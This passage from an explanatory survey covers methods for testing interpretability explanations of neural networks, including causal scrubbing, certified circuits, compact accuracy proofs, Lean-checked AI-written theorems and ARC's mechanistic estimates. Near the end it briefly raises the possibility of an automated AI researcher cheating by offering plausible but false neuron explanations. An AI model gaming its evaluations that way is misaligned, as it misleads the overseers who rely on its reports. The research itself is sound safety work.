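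In a later comment on the Redwood article, one co-author wrote of these percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". The co-author also said that the team gave up interpretability research because of the results, and recommended judging explanations by how useful they are, for example for finding inputs that make the network fail. Another commenter had run a similar test on the account of modular addition and reported that it held up quite well.

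Causal scrubbing has been more clearly useful for improving explanations. Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue repeated text. If "B" followed "A" earlier, they predict "B" after the next "A". In the simple account, the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Testing this account in a two-layer model preserved only 35% of the performance. When the researchers revised the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens and to include some further routes for information, the figure rose to 86%.

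### Passing for the wrong reason

The first version of the bracket hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket and still kept 88% of the performance. Adding the check raised this to 93%. The two versions differ only on strings such as )((), which start with a closing bracket but have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The random test set contained few of these. On a test set made up of such strings, the first version would be wrong about the two heads every time. The researchers could not have worked out from the 88% score which check was missing.

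The same thing can happen when two properties nearly always occur together in the test data. If they always occur together, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other, because every permitted replacement preserves both. An explanation that names the wrong property then passes the test but fails on inputs that have only one of the two properties.

An explanation can also score well by leaving something out. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On test data where the rule always applies, these components only do harm. Leaving them out of the explanation improves its score, but the explanation will be wrong about inputs where they are needed.

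Sometimes the replacements themselves improve performance. In one experiment on the bracket network, the researchers split the input to the third head into several terms and replaced each separately. This more detailed hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy, but the share of performance kept rose from 77% to 84% because mixing terms from different strings diluted a misleading signal in the unsplit input. The researchers suggest letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever that lowers its score most, so that vagueness cannot raise an explanation's score.

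### Scores that depend on the test

Miller and colleagues list six choices in designing an ablation test, apart from the choice of performance measure:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere, along one connection, or along one path through the network
- which replacement values to use
- at which tokens to make the replacement
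- whether to corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices about method. It also re-tested the GPT-2 circuit and two other published circuits, and found that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the method often produced very different scores.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Averaging activations over many prompts about people and shops removes what differs between them but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. A circuit tested with averages therefore only has to choose the name, while one tested with zeros has to supply the grammar too. It also matters which prompt researchers run. If they run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components from a normal run, information from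 the normal prompt can still travel along connections outside the circuit. Running the normal prompt and corrupting those connections prevents this. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and ask researchers to state more precisely what they claim about a circuit.

Testing every path separately, as causal scrubbing does, avoids many unintended side effects. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments.

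Scores can also be hard to interpret. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that a circuit for one kind of ambiguous sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. The circuit preferred one reading about three and a half times as strongly as the model did. Another circuit scored 0.07. Faithfulness approached 1 as the researchers included more features, but slowly and with reversals, so adding a part of the real mechanism could make a circuit's score worse.

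Several groups have tried to set firmer standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Two of the six circuits it examined from earlier research could lose 20% of their connections and still approximate the model almost as well. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for locating circuits and variables on a common set of tasks and models. This makes the methods' scores comparable, although the benchmark's designers still had to choose among options like those listed above.

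*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes axioms that any valid interpretation must satisfy, much as mathematicians define a group by its axioms. The central requirement is that the interpretation capture the meaning of the model's computation. An analyst must then provide an interpretation and give evidence that it satisfies the axioms. Palumbo and colleagues did this for the modular addition network and for a network trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of either-or conditions can all hold together. The axioms specify what the evidence must support, but evidence from a sample of inputs is still weaker than a proof.

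### Circuits with guarantees

All these tests run the network on particular inputs, whereas researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about every input in a region. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can prove that a classifier always recognises dogs, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. But people can state exactly that small changes to a picture should not change its classification, or that a circuit should agree with the network it came from.

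*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used this to find circuits with guarantees. The method connects the full network and a copy of the candidate circuit to the same input. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The search starts with the full network and goes through its components one by one, removing each one if the verifier can still prove agreement without it.

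The guarantee for each circuit in the table covers three test images and every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.001 to 0.015 in each value, depending on the task. It applies to the network's score for the right class or, in the aircraft task, to its single output. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a check on the three images only, which took less than a second, and then used the verifier to see how many of those circuits agreed with the network on all the nearby images too.

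| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, checked on images only | Average circuit size, certified | Image-only circuits that hold throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
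| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that matched the network on three images failed to match it on some image nearly identical to one of them. The certified circuits avoid this with only a few more components. However, they stay small only when the certification covers small changes to the images. When Hadad and colleagues let each value of the digit images change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits contained 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average, which hardly simplifies the network.

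These circuits still replace the missing components with zeros. A second guarantee instead requires the circuit to agree with the network on the given images whichever activations the missing components take from images in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard, depending on the task. Finding a circuit guaranteed to meet it took between 3 and 90 minutes.

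Hadad and colleagues also examined what it means for a circuit to have no unnecessary parts. Suppose a circuit takes the XOR of three parts, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time would keep all three, even though the first is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if it requires both guarantees together and the regions meet certain conditions. It can still miss a smaller circuit made of different parts, and finding the smallest circuit takes longer.

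The guarantees cover agreement between two sets of outputs. They don't establish what any neuron in the circuit represents, so a certified circuit still needs an explanation.

### Certified statements about attention

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about what happens inside a transformer. For a given attention head, it certifies which token receives the most attention, whether certain tokens together receive at least a given share, or how widely the attention spreads.

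Their calculations use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose that, across a region of inputs, the first token's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. The third token always gets at least 0.2, so when the first has 0.5, the second can have at most 0.3. The first token's weight therefore stays above the second's throughout the region, even though the ranges alone would allow both to be 0.5.

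The region contains every input that can be reached by shifting each number in the token embeddings by a tiny amount. Shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence. The guarantee shows that an observation doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the embeddings, but it doesn't cover any other text.

Certification can still separate heads that look alike. Wang and colleagues had classified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name and confirmed the expected pattern on all 60 for one head and on 36 for the other. With shifts of up to 0.0005, they could certify the first head's most-attended token on every prompt, but the second head's on only one. With shifts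 of up to 0.002, they could not certify either head on any prompt.

The next table gives the share of cases in which they certified the most-attended token. The upper limit comes from a search for counterexamples, which rules out the remaining cases.

| Model | Parameters | Layer | Largest shift | Certified | Upper limit | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | First | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
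| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

These models are far larger than the image networks, but only the first-layer results are fully proved. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers, estimate the approximation error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of up to 2. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but the certificates for later layers again depend on sampling.

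For BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model, they also tried regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual ones. Two heads that had seemed equally stable differed in these wider regions, and the share of certified cases fell to 57% or less for both. A head with stable attention is not necessarily important. In a tiny model trained to find a repeated token, the head with the steadier attention was the better one to remove, because the task requires attention that shifts with the input.

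### Compared with a proof for every input

A failed intervention test can show that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Passing the test supports the hypothesis only for inputs like those sampled, and only against rival hypotheses that predicted a different result. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two groups analysed the same model and published explanations that each appeared valid but described contradictory mechanisms.

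Certified methods extend the evidence from a sample to infinitely many inputs, but so far only to inputs very close to ones already chosen. A faulty case like the one in TimSort could remain undiscovered outside these small regions. Only a proof that covers every input would rule it out, and proofs of a network's accuracy are meant to do this. Such a proof concerns only the network's answers, so testing the steps would still require interventions, as with the hand-built network for finding the smaller number.

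## Proving a model's accuracy from its mechanism

The proof that the hand-built ten-weight network finds the smaller of two numbers takes a few lines and covers every pair of unequal numbers. It is short because the weights are exactly 1 and −1, so the unwanted terms cancel. Trained weights only come close to such values, so a proof about a trained network has to account for the terms that don't cancel. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this for a small transformer.

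### What a proof has to contain

A theorem about accuracy needs a specification, which gives the right answer for every input, and an input distribution, which sets how much each input counts. Gross and colleagues chose a task where both are simple. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. All 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences count equally.

The proof also needs a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns a percentage. A mathematical argument has to show that this percentage is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The complete proof consists of that argument and a record of the program's run on one network. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length.

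Two verifiers can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of the network. One always returns 0%, which is true of every network and therefore useless. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Running the network on fewer inputs shortens this brute-force proof but weakens the bound. For example, running a perfect network on half of the inputs proves only that it is at least 50% accurate. A compact proof has to guarantee more accuracy than a shortened brute-force proof that uses the same number of operations.

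An explanation of the network can help, as long as the verifier doesn't have to trust it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, require that

verifier's result (weights, task, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

for every explanation, true or false. Without this rule, someone could submit "this network is always right" as the explanation and get a guarantee of 100%. With it, a false explanation can make the guarantee weaker but never wrong.

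Finally, the proof has to put an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from those of the idealised algorithm. Suppose the idealised algorithm scores the right answer at least 5 points above every wrong one. If the verifier can prove that the real weights reduce this lead by at most 4 points, the real network also gives the right answer. If it can only prove a limit of 6 points, it has to count the input as an error, even though the network may get it right.

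In a podcast interview, *40* (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross explained that "compact" refers to the time it takes to check a proof. The time people spend studying the network, or a computer spends searching for an explanation, doesn't count.

### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights. Each has one attention layer with a single head and no ReLU layer, and was trained on fewer than 2.5% of the possible sequences. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

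At the last position, where the network gives its answer, the attention head assigns a weight to each of the four numbers. The weight grows about 3.4-fold for each step up in size, and hardly depends on the order of the numbers or on which one comes last. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For example, full attention to 40 puts the score for 40 about 22 points above the average score for other numbers.

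In the sequence 12, 40, 25, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 40. If 39 replaces 31, 40's share falls to 77%. In 39, 40, 39, 39, its share is only 53%, and the score for 40 is about 1.5 points above the score for 39, so small effects elsewhere in the network could change the answer. Copying is also unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. Only 2,401 sequences contain no number above 6, so such cases were rare in training.

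Other parts of the network have no obvious function. The last number also affects the output without passing through the attention head, and the positions of the numbers slightly change the attention weights. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. The effect can therefore be ignored for most purposes, but a verifier has to account for it because it might still be harmful for some sequences.

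### Removing cases

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proofs that use the mechanism to different degrees. The table shows three of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Combinations of numbers to consider | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | About 87,000 triples | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
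| Sub-cubic | About 2,000 pairs | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses little more than the fact that the network's output is a sum. The network gives a wrong answer only if the contributions towards that answer outweigh the contribution of the largest number. Each smaller number, or distractor, adds its own term to the sum. If two different distractors can together cause an error, then so can two copies of the more harmful one.

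The verifier therefore only needs to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. For 20, 50, 7, 33, it checks sequences such as 20, 50, 20, 33 and 7, 50, 7, 33. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The verifier assumes the least favourable order of the numbers instead of trying every order. The number of triples of largest, last and other number grows with the cube of the number of symbols, which gives the proof its name.

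This shortcut lowers the proven accuracy by almost five percentage points, because one failure disqualifies many sequences. If the network is wrong about 7, 50, 7, 33, the verifier has to count as wrong every sequence that contains a 7 and has the same largest and last numbers, including many that the network gets right.

The sub-cubic proof also relies on the fact that a number well below the largest gets little attention, whatever the last number is. Its exact value therefore makes little difference, so the verifier assumes that copying any such number does as much damage as copying the worst one. It then has to consider only the largest and last numbers jointly, which leaves about 2,000 pairs.

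Distractors close to the largest number still get a lot of attention, and the verifier counts sequences with such distractors as errors. About 6% of all sequences contain a number one below the largest, and about 12% contain a number one or two below it. Counting these sequences as errors explains part of the fall from 95% to 70%.

The sub-cubic proof saves a factor of 16 in operations, which seems small for a loss of 25 percentage points in proven accuracy. The saving would be much greater with more symbols. A language model may have 50,000 tokens, which can form 125 trillion triples but only 2.5 billion pairs.

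The advantage over brute force is clearer for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. Testing could cover only a negligible share of the possible sequences, so the mechanism makes possible a guarantee that nobody could have established by running the network.

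### Assuming the worst

Gross and colleagues call their version of ablation pessimal because the verifier gives each unexplained component the values that would reduce accuracy the most. This is necessary because the guarantee must hold even if those components push the model away from the right answer.

Adding up the worst case of each component can give a total much lower than any the network produces. Suppose two components both depend on the largest number. In case A, the first contributes 10 points to the right answer and the second contributes between −1 and 1. In case B, the first contributes 0 and the second between 9 and 11. The total is never below 9. But a verifier that minimizes each component separately adds 0 and −1 to get −1, because it combines minimums from different cases.

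The remedy is to move the second component's average for each case into the first component. The first component is then 10 in both cases and the remainder is never below −1, so the verifier's lower bound is 9. This rearrangement raises the accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations. Knowing the mechanism helps because it shows which components depend strongly on which numbers.

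The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits each network. In the idealised account, attention depends only on a number's size. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks closer to this ideal. In one type, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. Across all 102 proofs, however, those that use more of the mechanism guarantee lower accuracy, because they are also shorter and replace more of the network with approximations. A low guarantee therefore doesn't mean an explanation is bad unless the competing proofs are of similar length.

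### Why small errors compound

The network computes attention by multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. Their product contains one dominant pattern, which depends on size and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like random noise. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the noise is small, but this takes many operations. A shorter proof would remove the dominant pattern from each matrix and use only the magnitudes of what remains to put an upper limit on the noise in the product.

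This fails because the verifier doesn't account for the leftovers mostly cancelling. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have unrelated signs, the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times as large as a single term. In the worst case all the signs agree and the sum is 32 times as large. Each multiplication therefore increases the worst-case overestimate by another factor of 5.7, which comes to about 180 after three multiplications.

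Gross and colleagues found that the limit on the noise in their networks was orders of magnitude above its actual size, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. More careful ways of calculating the limit, which still avoid multiplying out the attention matrices, gave a guaranteed accuracy of about 32%.

For this network, multiplying out the matrices is practical for the verifier. Gross told Filan that the difficulty becomes serious when non-linear layers separate the matrices. The verifier then has to consider every combination of neurons being on or off, which can take as long as running the network on every input. The same problem arose with the rectangles in the modular addition network, whose errors cancel in practice for reasons nobody could state briefly.

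When Filan asked how much of a proof deals with error terms and how much with the network's main algorithm, Gross answered, "Essentially all of it is dealing with annoying error terms." The proof for quicksort has no error terms, because every line of the program has a purpose. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors in a network don't build up. If so, someone could understand the algorithm completely and still be unable to prove that the network carries it out.

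### Two explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also help decide between competing explanations. In the case that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, two teams published contradictory accounts of the same model, a network that multiplies elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. One example is the numbers 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113. Another is S5, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

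In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the result with every possible answer. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that the networks use a process of elimination. In their account, each neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular set, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of all answers outside that set.

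Wu and colleagues looked at the weights again and found a structure that both accounts had missed. In the simplest version for S5, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and every rearrangement of the five objects shuffles the points in the same way. The network measures the points along one direction, giving them values that we can take to be 1 to 5.

Suppose the network has to combine y, done first, with x, done second. There is a neuron for every pair of an object j and a final place i, which makes 25. To end up in place i, an object has to be in the place from which x moves things to i, and we can call this place x⁻¹(i). After y, object j is in place y(j). The neuron computes ReLU(x⁻¹(i) − y(j)), and when it is active it lowers the scores of all answers that move j to i. Adding up the 25 neurons gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer,

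score of answer z = − sum over all five objects j of ReLU(x⁻¹(z(j)) − y(j)).

If z is the right answer, x⁻¹(z(j)) equals y(j) for every object, so all five terms are zero. For example, if y swaps the first two objects, both lists of places are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. For a wrong answer, the two lists contain the same five numbers in different orders. The first list must then have the larger number for at least one object, which makes the score negative, so the right answer always has the highest score.

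This structure explains what both earlier teams saw. The neurons' weights come from the kind of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. Each neuron's input from x or y depends only on what happens to one object or place, which produces the sets that Stander and colleagues described. Neither team specified how the neurons together single out the right answer.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

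Wu and colleagues then wrote a verifier for their explanation. It builds an idealised network from the labels that the explanation assigns to the neurons, and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the next highest. This lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so the idealised network only has to be run once. The verifier then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this bound.

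They trained 100 networks on S5. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This speed advantage should grow for larger groups, because brute-force time rises with the cube of the number of elements and proof time with the square.

For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, different neurons measured the points along different directions, and others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The defective networks also showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so those patterns alone would not have revealed the problem.

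A verifier based on the account by Stander and colleagues returned an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the account by Chughtai and colleagues either, because it doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

These zeros are weaker evidence than the high guarantees. A proof of 95% accuracy shows that the explanation captures enough of the network to account for its answers. A result of 0% may only mean that the verifier was too conservative, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier they wrote for the rival explanation may have this problem. Someone has to translate an informal explanation into a verifier, and there is no rule for finding the most favourable translation.

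Intervention tests had not resolved the dispute. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with a series of interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not work as the account describes, they found effects in the same direction. Chughtai and colleagues had also been puzzled that networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix for S5 much more often than another of the same size. The new explanation accounts for this because the common type needs only 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

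Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the dispute as one of theory choice, or how to choose between two scientific theories that both fit the observations. They compared four interpretability methods by the standards that philosophers of science apply to theories and found compact proofs promising, partly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, which they think the field often neglects. Jaburi also co-wrote the group study, so this is not an outside opinion, but the study supports it. Being short does not improve an explanation's score on an intervention test.

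### Attempts on language models

All of these proofs required people to work out a new argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models and proposes a general procedure. The procedure starts with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe a model's activations in many layers at once using a single list of features, most of which are inactive for any given input. A proof procedure that works for any crosscoder could apply to any model that has one.

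The procedure first calculates how well the model would do if the crosscoder described it perfectly. It then limits the error of that description layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, so the limit on the error can compound from layer to layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit after ten layers is about 102, even if the actual error never grows.

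Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof is short only if features can be handled one at a time, so it assumes that each neuron responds only to its strongest feature. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the feature input to a neuron on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 80%, while the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations rose by only 20%. In one test, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of a middle layer. This preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance when it was trained with a milder penalty, compared with 10% when it was trained without one.

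The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The procedure gave useful bounds within single ReLU layers but no useful guarantee for the whole model. Even a successful proof would cover less than the proofs for the small networks, because nobody can specify the right continuation of every text. The procedure instead concerns the model's loss on a particular collection of texts, and a model could still fail on others. Gross, one of the paper's two contacts, had told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet worked out whether a crosscoder proof would need fewer operations than brute force.

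Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a more limited property. Researchers often read a language model's features from a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate part of the original. Ladner and Althoff calculated an upper bound on how far a replacement for one layer of GPT-2 could differ from the layer's real activations or output when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. The bound was higher in later layers. The largest differences they found by searching for bad cases were also greater there, so the replacements do get worse, and the bound does not rise only because the verifier overestimates the error.

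Training the replacement with the verifier's result as part of its loss reduced the limit for one layer by about 90%. The layers still could not be combined into a guarantee for the whole model, because that would require every activation one layer can produce to lie within the region certified for the next. In an example from the sixth layer, the certified region was five times too small.

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) proves a tight bound on the error from compressing a single weight matrix. But covering a whole model requires multiplying these bounds through the layers, and the growth factor reached 530 for models with up to seven billion parameters.

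### What AI-written proofs change

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used proof checker, and its checks make it safe to let an AI write proofs. Lean has accepted the proofs of all twelve theorems about compressed transformers. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean.

AI has also found new theorems about transformers. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) started from an observation about a modular addition network. The output of a single attention head indicated little about whether a number was odd or even, but the outputs of all the heads together showed it almost perfectly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how many heads a transformer with one attention layer and no ReLU layer needs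 to compute a given yes-or-no function of a string of bits.

The model worked on the problem without help for about nine and a half hours. It proved, among other things, that deciding whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s takes exactly n heads. One head can only compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, which isn't enough for two or more bits. When the researchers then asked for a version in Lean, the model produced it in 22 minutes. They had worked hard to state the problem precisely, and afterwards they checked that the Lean theorems had the intended meaning.

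These theorems hold for every possible setting of the weights, so their proofs don't have to limit any noise. For the same reason, the theorems don't establish which algorithm a particular trained network uses. They can show that a computation has to be spread over several heads, but not how a given network spreads it.

People still have to check theorem statements even when they no longer need to check the proofs. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a verified program that learns finite-state machines through queries. Its authors wrote the core proofs, and an AI agent added others, including the final correctness theorems. They conclude that the reviewer's remaining task is "checking that the theorem statements express the intended properties". Lean would accept a valid proof about an incomplete specification, such as one for sorting that omits the requirement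 that the output contain the same elements as the input.

A theorem can also be about a slightly different network from the one that runs. Gross and colleagues treat weights as exact real numbers, although computers round them, and leave the effect of rounding for later work. *TorchLean* (2026) is a framework for defining, running and verifying networks within Lean. It uses the same definition of a network to run it and to check certificates that other programs can supply, which makes it harder for the network in the proof to differ from the one that runs.

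Automated proof-writing therefore removes much of the work that *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies as the bottleneck. In the study of networks that find the largest of four numbers, people proved by hand that the verifier never overstates accuracy. An AI could now write such proofs for many tasks and have Lean check them. But this doesn't make the verifier faster or raise the accuracy it can guarantee. Those depend on whether there is a short reason why a particular network's errors stay small, and whether anyone has found it.

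AI might also help find short explanations of why a model is accurate. Gross told Filan that proofs could give an automated researcher a target that it cannot reach by cheating. It is hard to tell how good an AI's labels for neurons are, even when they sound plausible. But if the AI has to turn its explanation into a proof that a sound verifier checks, the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees measure the explanation's quality, and a false explanation improves neither. Automated search could therefore try far more explanations than people can, though it would still fail if no short explanation exists.

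Gross doesn't expect compact proofs to guarantee anything useful about models as developers now deploy them. He sees a better chance where the stakes are high enough for developers to retrain a model to fit a partial explanation, and he has advised projects that try to suppress the unexplained noise this way. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and give up certainty by assuming that the unexplained parts behave like random noise rather than in the worst possible way.

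## Estimating a model's accuracy from its weights without proof

ARC, whose researchers built the two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two numbers, works on estimates that, unlike a proof, don't assume the worst about unexplained errors. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed the general rule of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a relation between them. A later finding can therefore change the estimate.

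ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one flagged output, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. If someone discovers that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹².

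ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than from sample runs. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but it illustrates the difference with a network whose average output should be 0 according to a simple analysis. Suppose someone tries a hundred of the million possible inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, on the assumption that the hundred inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimate would be 0.0001, because only the checked inputs are counted as 1 and the rest are still assumed to average 0. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require a reason why the other inputs also give 1.

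### Two ways to judge an estimate

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases for understanding networks completely. ARC holds that explaining a trained network means giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, or in practice its accuracy. A poor explanation gives a poor estimate. Someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten answers could estimate an accuracy of 10%.

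One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network is 95.3% accurate, 10,000 runs on random inputs typically estimate this to within about 0.2 percentage points, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. A mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling if its average squared error is no larger for the same number of operations. The average has to cover many networks, since a bad method can be right about one by luck.

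The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Guessing one coin toss correctly is one bit of surprise, and guessing ten in a row is ten bits. An explanation adds to the total whenever it relies on a check of the weights that could easily have come out differently. Any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains given the explanation also counts.

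Some surprise is acceptable because training selects networks that do well. Someone who tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best should expect it to have had about ten bits of luck. ARC therefore considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

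### Networks with 10 and 32 weights

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest are recurrent. They read a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and should output the position of the second-largest. The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to output the position of the smaller one.

Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is the larger number and negative when x₁ is. A ReLU neuron is a linear function for as long as it stays active or stays inactive, and this network adds no constants. The plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) therefore splits into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

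Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

for some fixed a₀ and a₁. ARC showed that both are positive in all six wedges. The table describes the three wedges with a positive x₀, and the three with a negative x₀ work in a similar way.

| Second number, x₁ | Coefficients | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Well below x₀ | a₀ is larger | Positive, which is correct |
| In a range around x₀ | Almost equal | Changes sign very close to x₁ = x₀ |
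| Well above x₀ | a₁ is larger | Negative, which is correct |

The network can only make mistakes in the two middle wedges, where the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. Because of this difference, its answer changes along a line that is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the line x₀ = x₁. It is wrong about the pairs between the two lines. There is one such gap on each side of the origin, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Random pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction, which gives

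error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC then counted the surprise:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons so that the input weights are 1 and −1, which is possible for any such network | 0 |
| Check the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
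| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two middle wedges | 22 |
| Surprise that remains about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

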